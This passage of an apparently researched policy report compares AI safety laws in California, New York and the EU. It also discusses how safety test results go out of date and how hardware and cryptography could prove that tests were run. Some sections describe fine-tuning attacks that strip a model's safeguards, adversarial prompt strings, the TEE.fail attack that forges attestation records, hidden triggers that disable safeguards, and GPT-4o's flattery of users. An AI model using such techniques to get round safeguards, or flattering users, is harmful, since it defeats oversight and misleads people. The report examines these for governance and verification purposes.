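The disclosure statement is more like a company registration than a safety attestation. It names the developer, its main owners and people the state can contact, and contains no test results. A developer that operates in New York without one can owe $1,000 a day, and the office can add this to the Act's other penalties. New York City can charge an employer more, $1,500 a day, for using an unaudited hiring tool.

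The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. New York has already opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will review developers' frameworks with the state and run its own evaluations of advanced AI systems. A similar Illinois law, which adds independent audits, also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

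### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it learns that the model will.

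Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, test it against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties apply whatever the provider's own framework contains, so a provider can't satisfy the Act merely by promising very little and doing it, though that might be enough in California.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

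Under that chapter, a provider writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must define risk levels in measurable terms, and the provider may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The provider also sends the AI Office a report on each model, including its test results, normally by the time of release. Officials can therefore learn more than they can in California, but customers may learn less because the public gets summaries at most.

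The Code is also stricter about outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They must give these evaluators enough time, information and access, which can include access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories are exempt if the model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if they made reasonable efforts and could not find suitable evaluators. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few suitable evaluators.

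The Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties under the Act's chapter on these models, or that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model. The chapter has no general ban on misleading the public, though other European laws may apply.

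The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
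| Main reader of the test results | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The AI Office |
| Outside testing | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Required by the Code, with exceptions |
| False statements | Banned on catastrophic risk and following the framework | Same as California | Fines for misleading the Commission when it formally requests information |
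| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for registration | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million. If releasing a model a week early brought in an extra $10 million, the developer would still make money even if it were certain to pay California's full fine for one broken promise. Bad publicity and other lawsuits might still deter it.

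### When the developer writes the rules

SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine self-certification with disclosure-based liability. Suppose a developer's framework promises that two outside teams will test every model for hacking ability before release. If the developer releases a model that only one team has tested, it has broken the law, even though no legislature required two teams. No such law backed the promises developers made to the White House in 2023.

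This approach lets companies update their methods without waiting for legislators, who would struggle to write good tests for models that don't exist yet. It also made the laws easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

One objection is that a vague framework is easy to comply with. If the sentence about two outside teams instead read "We may consider outside testing as appropriate", the developer could skip the tests and still be in compliance. If two developers both skipped the tests, only the one that had specifically promised them would have broken the law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance, using a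 four-level scale, and found only partial or vague alignment. It says the law provides "disclosure of intent" and argues that catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. It does not assess what developers have done under the law.

How strong is the temptation to be vague? Imagine a framework with ten precise promises, each with a 5% chance of being broken in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is

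$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

But the expected number of breaches is only 0.5, so the expected fine in California is at most $500,000 a year, even if the Attorney General catches every breach. A company with over $500 million in revenue can afford that. Fines this small do little to deter breaches, but they also give developers little reason to weaken their promises. Lawyers may worry more about an official finding that the company broke its own safety rules, which customers and shareholders could use against it.

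Companies can also limit this risk by keeping the legally binding document separate from more ambitious promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. Separate documents can make sense because a law and a company's own policy may cover different things. But anyone relying on a promise needs to check which document it is in. Breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy doesn't violate the SB 53 framework, although misleading the public about that promise could still be illegal.

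Developers can also change the framework, but SB 53 requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The text doesn't clearly prohibit a developer from loosening a rule, releasing a model under the new version a week later, and publishing the change after that.

Supporters of publication can reply that outsiders can compare even vague frameworks, and legislators can tighten them. Once one company promises to bring in outside auditors, its competitors will find it harder to call this impractical. California's technology department must also recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. If the legislature acts on the advice, that could keep the thresholds from becoming outdated the way the accredited investor rule did.

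### Comparing the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, made this kind of comparison in their 2025 study of the twelve frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. They published the quotations and reasoning behind every score. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The results support both the objection and the reply. Companies often used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing their most important decisions, such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some frameworks measure a company's risk relative to its competitors, which could let the whole industry become less careful.

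However, a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (such as who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median was 20%. A legislature could therefore demand quite a lot while asking only for things that at least one company has already promised.

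Comparison doesn't guarantee improvement, though. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clearly justifying the change. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify such changes, which at least makes them easier to notice.

The scores rate written commitments, so a careless company with a polished document could score better than a careful one with a short document. Scoring also involves judgment. Stelling and colleagues assessed frameworks that companies wrote under a voluntary agreement, so the scores aren't evidence of how developers write when a state can fine them.

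### What developers disclosed about outside testing

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute used public documents and companies' answers to a survey to compare what eight companies had disclosed about outside safety testing before release. Five reported some outside testing. The institute found no mention of any for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

| Company | Testers named | Longest continuous access | Can testers publish? |
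|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Not given | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Nine organisations | Between two and three weeks | Work done before release needs approval |
| Google DeepMind | None | Between three and five weeks | Not given |
| xAI | None | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | A Chinese government-affiliated academy | Not given | Yes, after release |

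All five developers could claim that outsiders had tested their models, but the testing arrangements were very different. xAI reported giving testers the longest access but didn't name them, so nobody outside the company could ask them what they found. Google DeepMind's own experts rated the severity of the problems that outside testers found. OpenAI deployed its model widely among its own staff before the outside tests ended, and it had the final say over which of the testers' findings went into its system card.

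Microsoft, one of OpenAI's nine testers, was a major shareholder in OpenAI and therefore not a third party by ISO/IEC's definition. SB 53 requires transparency reports to disclose the extent to which "third-party evaluators" were involved, but it doesn't define the term.

The institute did not repeat any of the tests, and much of its information came from the companies. A company with no disclosed testing may still have done some. The comparison also shows only how much access testers had, not how well they used it. Even so, a customer reading any developer's report could ask the same questions: who tested the model, which version they tested, how long they tested it, and whether they could publish a bad result.

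### Outside the United States

Most countries have no comparable duties to enforce. For their draft survey of August 2026, Schwab and colleagues read the original laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. They recorded each provision on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibitions and reporting incidents, and noted when a jurisdiction had nothing on one of these subjects.

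Eleven of the twenty had at least one provision on each of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Most governments that took an interest in the models themselves had set up organisations to study them, but almost none of these organisations could act on a bad result. This kind of count treats a sentence in a national strategy the same as an article in a statute, and it doesn't show whether anyone enforces the provisions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which used public information to assess 24 countries, similarly found most of them weaker on evaluation, verification and compliance than on setting up institutions.

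Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether people in these countries could rely on the paperwork that developers prepare for the EU. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full documentation only to Europeans, because producing a second, less detailed set costs very little. Others reply that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that everyone would benefit from the stricter model because building a separate one for each market would be expensive. Both views could be right, since a user in Kenya might get a model that its developer tested to European standards but have no access to the evidence.

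### Nobody has checked compliance yet

No one seems to have published a systematic review of how well developers complied with SB 53 in its first year. An outsider could check whether a large developer had published a framework and whether a report came out by the release date. But they would need internal records or a whistleblower to find out whether the developer followed its framework.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on critical safety incidents, and the state's Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower disclosures. Both must combine the information and remove names, so a hospital deciding whether to trust a particular developer won't be able to tell whether that developer is in the reports.

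## 2023 to 2026: how long a safety test result stays valid

A true attestation can become misleading as the model, its uses, the outside world and the tests change. Developers and regulators have tried several remedies since 2023, and Anthropic has substantially rewritten its rule twice.

### How results go out of date

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Repeating the old tests after an update isn't enough if the update changes something they don't measure.

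Customers modify models too, often by fine-tuning them (training them a little more on chosen examples). In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. A developer's test of the original model is therefore weak evidence of how safe a customer's fine-tuned copy is.

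A model can also become more capable without any further training. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave the company's PaLM model school mathematics problems. It solved about 18% when the examples in its prompt showed only answers, and 57% when they also showed the working. According to Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that adding supporting structures and tools to a model could also bring out dangerous abilities such as deception and hacking. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) and found that most improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

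Safety tests sometimes omit even well-known techniques. In the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 evaluations did not prompt the model to reason step by step, the method that had tripled PaLM's score two years earlier. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

Sometimes the model and its users stay the same, but attackers learn a new method. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a way to compute strings of odd-looking text that make a model comply with a harmful request. They computed the strings on models with public weights and found that they often worked on commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. Older tests of those commercial models' safeguards no longer showed what an attacker could do.

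Outside changes can also make a model less worrying. Anthropic (2023) allowed for relaxing the precautions around a model if, for example, defences against biological attacks improved. It would not relax them merely because a competitor had released an equally dangerous model, since every company could then use the others as an excuse.

Finally, a test can become too easy. In 2025 Anthropic could conveniently rule out a model's ability to automate AI research by checking whether it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails these tasks clearly can't replace a researcher, but one that passes might or might not be able to. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of one of its entry-level researchers, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective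 judgment than it would like. The clear results for earlier models remain valid, but Anthropic can't get equally convincing results for their successors.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contained the earliest detailed re-test trigger at a big developer. In the first version, Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute includes gains from better training methods, so a method that made a model perform as though it had been trained with four times the computation would trigger a new test, even if the developer used no more computation. The trigger therefore doesn't become outdated as training methods improve, as SB 1047's fixed compute threshold would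 have.

Anthropic also wanted a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would raise the alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model just below the alarm level at one test could be at four times that level by the next. That would leave a factor of

$$\frac{6}{4} = 1.5$$

for further training while the company finished its tests. But if someone discovered a technique worth a fivefold increase in compute the day after a test, it would use up nearly the whole buffer at once.

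Under the 2023 policy, if a released model proved more capable than its tests had shown, enough to cross the alarm level, Anthropic would also stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

A year later Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, because its staff were still improving their methods, and that it had extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also reported that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. This is a much more serious problem than a three-day delay, because without the buffer there was no particular reason to think that testing at every fourfold increase was often enough.

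By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. The policy defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. The six months were measured "in calendar time" because nobody had a good way to measure the improvements. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it doesn't distinguish six months of rapid discoveries from six months without any.

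The February 2026 rewrite changed the approach. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly released models, and some internal ones, as of a stated date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also explain where its safeguards have departed from those it described last time. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public.

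A Risk Report is more useful to a customer than a test score because it covers the model and its safeguards together. But "significantly more capable" is harder to check than the old "four times the effective compute". The compute figure also came from Anthropic's own measurements, but an auditor could have asked to see the calculation.

### How much change is "substantial"?

Many laws impose new duties when a model is modified rather than on a set date. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but it doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer's framework has to explain how the company decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer therefore sets its own threshold and then has to follow it, as with much else in SB 53.

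The EU AI Act defines "substantial modification" for high-risk systems. It means a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider assessed and documented in advance don't count. Much like the Blue Guide's rule for ordinary products, this definition could reward a provider for planning very broadly.

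The size of a modification is another possible measure of whether a safety test needs repeating. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider. The main criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took $10^{25}$ operations to train, the threshold would be about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. Fine-tuning on ten examples uses a tiny fraction of that, but it was enough to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Commission's criterion would therefore be a poor way to decide when to repeat a safety test, though it might be a sensible way to decide who should write the documentation for what is practically a new model.

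It would be better to measure what the modification did. A company could run a short automated test after every change and repeat the full assessment if the results moved by more than a set amount. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories similarly run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they choose, which they might define by time, training compute, the number of users or the tools available to the model. Worrying results can then lead to a full assessment.

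### An argument with conditions attached

The Code also requires the developer's report on a model to justify why the risks are acceptable and to list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. The report then works like a safety case that the developer has to revise as evidence arrives.

Suppose a developer considers its model safe because the model has no internet access and can't complete a break-in on a test network. The developer could list two conditions that would each require it to update the report without waiting for an expiry date: someone connects the model to the internet, or new software helps the model complete the break-in.

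The Code requires an update whenever a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, new uses, serious incidents or near misses (even with a similar model), and better testing methods. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update and a full new assessment before releasing the change.

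For everything else, the developer only has to act within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. An update is also due every six months, but only for a company's most capable models on the market. A developer can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if a better model is less than a month away. When a company releases a better model, the older one can therefore drop off the six-month schedule, even if thousands of customers still use it. Those customers then depend on the developer to notice a new attack or a better test.

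| Rule | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Test for the next level of danger |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of other improvements | Carry out a full assessment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months | Publish a Risk Report |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | Publish an analysis of that model |
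| EU Code | Grounds to doubt the justification, or six months for the most capable models | Update the report and repeat whatever parts of the assessment are out of date |
| SB 53 | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | Publish a transparency report |

The Code has the widest trigger, and it also requires a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if the risks are no longer acceptable.

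### Watching the model in use

The Code also requires developers to keep monitoring after release so that they notice changes they need to act on. Developers can collect complaints, pay people who find flaws, or search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. As with testing before release, they must usually give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

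Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed within days. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit AI laboratory Transluce, objects that sampling a model's conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko contrasts this with the view of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, because he doesn't trust test environments alone.

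The value of monitoring depends on the type of harm. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot after three days, and most of its users probably weren't harmed. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, finding out three days later may be too late. Monitoring should therefore supplement testing before release. It also can't cover everyone, because a developer doesn't see what people do with a model they run on their own computers.

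### One day or a whole period

Accountants have a useful distinction for claims that need to hold for longer than a day. American companies that store other firms' data often hire an accountant to write a SOC 2 report on their controls, meaning the rules and systems that protect the data. There are two types:

- A Type 1 report covers whether the company had suitably designed controls on a particular date.
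- A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. The accountant tests a sample of cases and lists any failures.

Suppose an AI developer has a rule that only 20 employees can access a model's weights. A Type 1 report could confirm that the rule existed on 30 June and that the company had set up its systems to enforce it. The accountant preparing a Type 2 report would check access records from January to June and might find that a former employee kept access for three weeks after leaving.

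A system card is closer to a Type 1 report. It records how certain versions of a model performed in certain tests, and readers can't tell whether the company tested all the updates that followed. A period report could answer that question, if the auditor checks enough cases. Say a developer released 20 updates in six months and failed to test two of them. An auditor who picks five updates at random will miss both untested ones with a probability of

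$$\frac{15}{20} \times \frac{14}{19} \approx 55\%.$$

With so few updates, the auditor should simply check all of them.

Anthropic has moved some way towards period reports. In 2025, it expected audits of its stricter security measures to include sampling that checked whether the controls worked in practice. Since October 2024, it has also promised in its policy a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Anthropic specifies that this review will cover procedural compliance and "not substantive outcomes", so the company could pass it with a dangerous model.

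Period reports go out of date too. When a customer needs assurance for the time since a SOC 2 period ended, the company often writes a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. The company is again certifying itself, and a letter covering three months could span the release of a new model.

Still, six months of records would tell investors more about a company's general conduct than one good test result.

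### How long a safety margin lasts

Developers can allow for test results becoming outdated by leaving a gap between what a model can do now and the level they consider dangerous. The Code of Practice requires such a safety margin, which must allow for improvements after the assessment, among other things, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

A rough calculation is possible using the length of task that AI models can complete. METR measures this by how long the task would take a skilled person, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If this length doubles every $d$ months, it grows over $t$ months by a factor of

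$$2^{t/d},$$

and a safety margin of $m$ lasts for

$$d \times \log_2 m$$

months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later put it at roughly four months. The difference has practical consequences:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | How long a fourfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 2.8-fold | Eight months |
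| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 178 days, or just under six months |

Suppose a developer's best model can complete five-hour tasks, and the developer thinks that danger begins at 20 hours. If its attestation expires after six months, its best model by then would manage tasks of about 14 hours at the slower rate, which is comfortably below the threshold. At the faster rate it would manage almost 21 hours, so the attestation would expire slightly too late.

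The age of the evidence at publication also reduces the margin. An Anthropic Risk Report can describe the situation 30 days before it comes out, and the next one may be six months away, so the latest full account could be seven months old just before the new report appears. Over seven months, task length would grow 3.4-fold at the slower rate and about 5.2-fold at the faster one. The separate analyses of much more capable models should fill part of this gap.

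These numbers need a lot of caution because the doubling times describe a succession of new models. A single model doesn't double its abilities every four months, although new tools and prompts can improve it. The calculation suits a claim about everything a company offers, or about a product like ChatGPT whose developer regularly replaces the model behind it. A hospital that keeps using one fixed version can rely on its test result for longer, unless someone discovers a new attack.

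Task length is also only a rough measure of danger. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a model could do well on them and know little about pathogens, or the reverse. The measurements are also becoming less reliable as models become too capable for the tests. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it called its June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol not robust. These figures are too imprecise for anyone to choose confidently between six and eight months, but they do suggest that yearly renewal, which New York City requires for hiring tools, would be too infrequent for the most advanced developers.

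### The price of testing more often

Test results age quickly, but repeating the tests every month is difficult, partly because of the time they take. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2024 that it could run light automated tests within a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Its most thorough tests, which use experts and sometimes volunteers, could take several weeks. If thorough tests take six weeks, a company that repeats them every quarter will spend almost half the year testing, and results will be up to six weeks old when they appear.

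The paperwork seems more manageable. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage estimated that a company that already assessed major risks reasonably well would need at most one additional programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to meet the Code's extra demands on the most powerful models. The estimate leaves out the cost of the tests themselves for a company that had not been running them, and the draft changed before publication.

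The Institute's solution was to run light tests first and move on to thorough ones if the results were surprising. This saves a lot of work if the light tests reliably detect the warning signs, but the Institute considered it an open question whether they do.

Frequent testing also gives a dangerous model more chances to pass, as auditor shopping does. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time, and errors are independent from month to month, a developer that can publish the best of twelve monthly results has about a 72% chance of getting a pass.

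A regulator could instead treat any failure as decisive. But if the test also wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, that model has a

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Developers would soon start ignoring alarms or arguing about them. A sensible compromise is to require the publication of every result and to follow each failure with a more thorough test.

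Repetition can also make a test stricter. In its 2023 tests of whether a model could act autonomously, Anthropic gave the model ten tries at each task and counted a single success as proof of the ability. A model with a 10% chance of success per try would therefore have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. This rule is appropriate for a dangerous ability because an attacker can also try ten times.

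Test errors are rarely independent from one month to the next. If a test overlooks a particular danger, a model that poses that danger can pass twelve times in a row. Developers may also get used to the questions, and the questions may end up in a model's training data. A model that has learned the questions in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests will look safer than it is, while one that has learned the answers to a hacking test will look more dangerous than it is. Evaluators can avoid this by writing new questions for each round, but then the score may change only because the new questions are easier or harder. To compare rounds, they can keep some old questions secret and reuse them, as long as nobody leaks them.

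## 2025 and 2026: using hardware and cryptography to prove that a test was run

Secret test questions are hard to use when the model is secret too. If an evaluator sends the questions to the developer, the developer could train on them or invent the score. If the developer sends the model to the evaluator, somebody could steal it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is one way to avoid both problems. It is a sealed area of a processor with encrypted memory, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. Phones already use TEEs for biometric unlocking.

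### How a sealed test works

The method relies on fingerprints, which programmers call hashes. A fingerprint is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A developer can publish a model's fingerprint without revealing the model.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure in which an auditor and a regulator first agree on a test. It then works roughly as follows:

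1. The TEE starts up from published software and creates two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file, but only the TEE has the private key that decrypts it.
2. The hardware signs a record of the software's fingerprint and the public key. The developer and the auditor check the signature, so they know they aren't sending their secrets to an impostor.
3. The developer encrypts the model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
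4. The TEE decrypts everything, runs the test, and calculates the fingerprints of the model and the test.
5. The hardware signs a record that ties those fingerprints to the score, and the TEE publishes it in a public log.
6. An outsider checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key.

The auditor can test the model without seeing it or showing the developer the questions. Engineers call the signed record an attestation, and it fits this report's definition if the identified party is the hardware maker. Anyone relying on the record has to trust the hardware maker instead of the developer.

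Customers can then use the model inside another TEE, which shuts down if the model's fingerprint doesn't match the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record, so a customer could later prove which model produced it.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), XSum (summarising) and ToxicChat (handling toxic messages). They also ran the model on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip (GPU), the hardware that usually runs large models.

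| | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for the ordinary processor. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPUs with TEE support could cut the overhead to about five times.

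The model on the GPU was also slightly different, because the researchers compressed Llama to fit it into the TEE's limited memory, storing each weight less precisely. This compression probably explains part of Llama's lower MMLU score. Their procedure can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two are equally safe.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used a GPU with TEE support, an NVIDIA H100, together with an Intel processor. They report that their system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations, compared with the same secure machine without their fingerprinting rather than with an ordinary computer. The increase can be greater for large datasets. When they fingerprinted a collection of novels record by record, calculating some statistics about it took 577 minutes instead of 332.

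### When the developer owns the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed the TEE.fail attack. SecurityWeek reports that they placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs. With the keys that sign the records, an attacker can run an AI model outside any TEE and still produce a record that looks valid. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, the researchers forged a record full of nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust.

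The attacker needs physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope for their TEEs, and so do Chantasantitam and colleagues, whose prototype uses the Intel and NVIDIA technology that the attack affects. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and worries about hackers, but in a safety test the developer or its cloud partner may own the machine, and the developer has the most to gain from a forged result. The auditor should therefore keep the machine, or at least control who can get near it.

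Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on TEEs from several makers, so that a reader can choose which to trust. But every extra TEE is another place from which the model could leak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker can break any given maker's TEE, independently of the others. With three makers, the chance that all three records are worthless is only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one TEE leaks the model is

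$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%.$$

Developers who worry about theft would probably refuse.

### Spot checks on fine-tuning

A customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model can't easily tell whether the company did the work as agreed. The company could skip half the training or train a cheaper model. Running the whole job in a trusted execution environment (TEE) would prevent this, but large models don't fit in one.

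*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that checks small pieces of the job instead. AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. While the job runs at full speed on ordinary hardware, the company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their fingerprints to the customer. Afterwards, a TEE recalculates the blocks the customer picks. Like the factories' auditors in Gujarat, the company doesn't know in advance which pieces will be checked.

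For a model with 14 billion parameters, the record-keeping made training take 11% to 28% longer, depending on the size of the blocks. The checks are more likely to catch tampering that is spread across many blocks. A customer who checks ten of 1,000 blocks at random has about a 65% chance of catching the company if it tampered with 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if it tampered with one. A customer worried about a small but dangerous change, such as a hidden trigger that turns off the model's safeguards, would have to check far more blocks or guess where the change is likely to be.

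AFTUNE can also check that a particular answer came from the agreed model. The TEE's recalculation never matches the original exactly, because different chips round numbers differently, so the customer has to tolerate small differences. With bfloat16, a low-precision number format, the tolerance was wide enough to hide deliberate changes to an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend a more precise format for these checks.

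### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For an AI test, software turns the model's calculation into an enormous set of equations. The developer then produces a short proof that it knows weights satisfying the equations and matching a published fingerprint. Anyone checking the proof doesn't need to trust a chip maker or the computer's owner.

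*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to combine such proofs into a verified benchmark score. Checking a proof took seconds at most, but making one for a single calculation by a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes.

Later systems can handle much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one called zkLLM needed 388 seconds to make a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check it. For a model with 13 billion, Jin and colleagues put the extra time at up to 15 minutes per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take

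$$1{,}000 \times 15 \text{ minutes} = 250 \text{ hours},$$

or more than ten days, and a safety test may need thousands of answers. The developer could release the score first and the proof later, or prove many tokens at once on different computers. This shortens the wait but not the computing bill.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a method that takes milliseconds, but it provides a weaker cryptographic guarantee and relies on an assumption about how models behave. Proving that a developer trained a model as it claims is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long this would take for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up the times for individual operations, without proving a whole training run. For now, TEEs are the more practical choice for testing a large model.

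### This model, this test, this score

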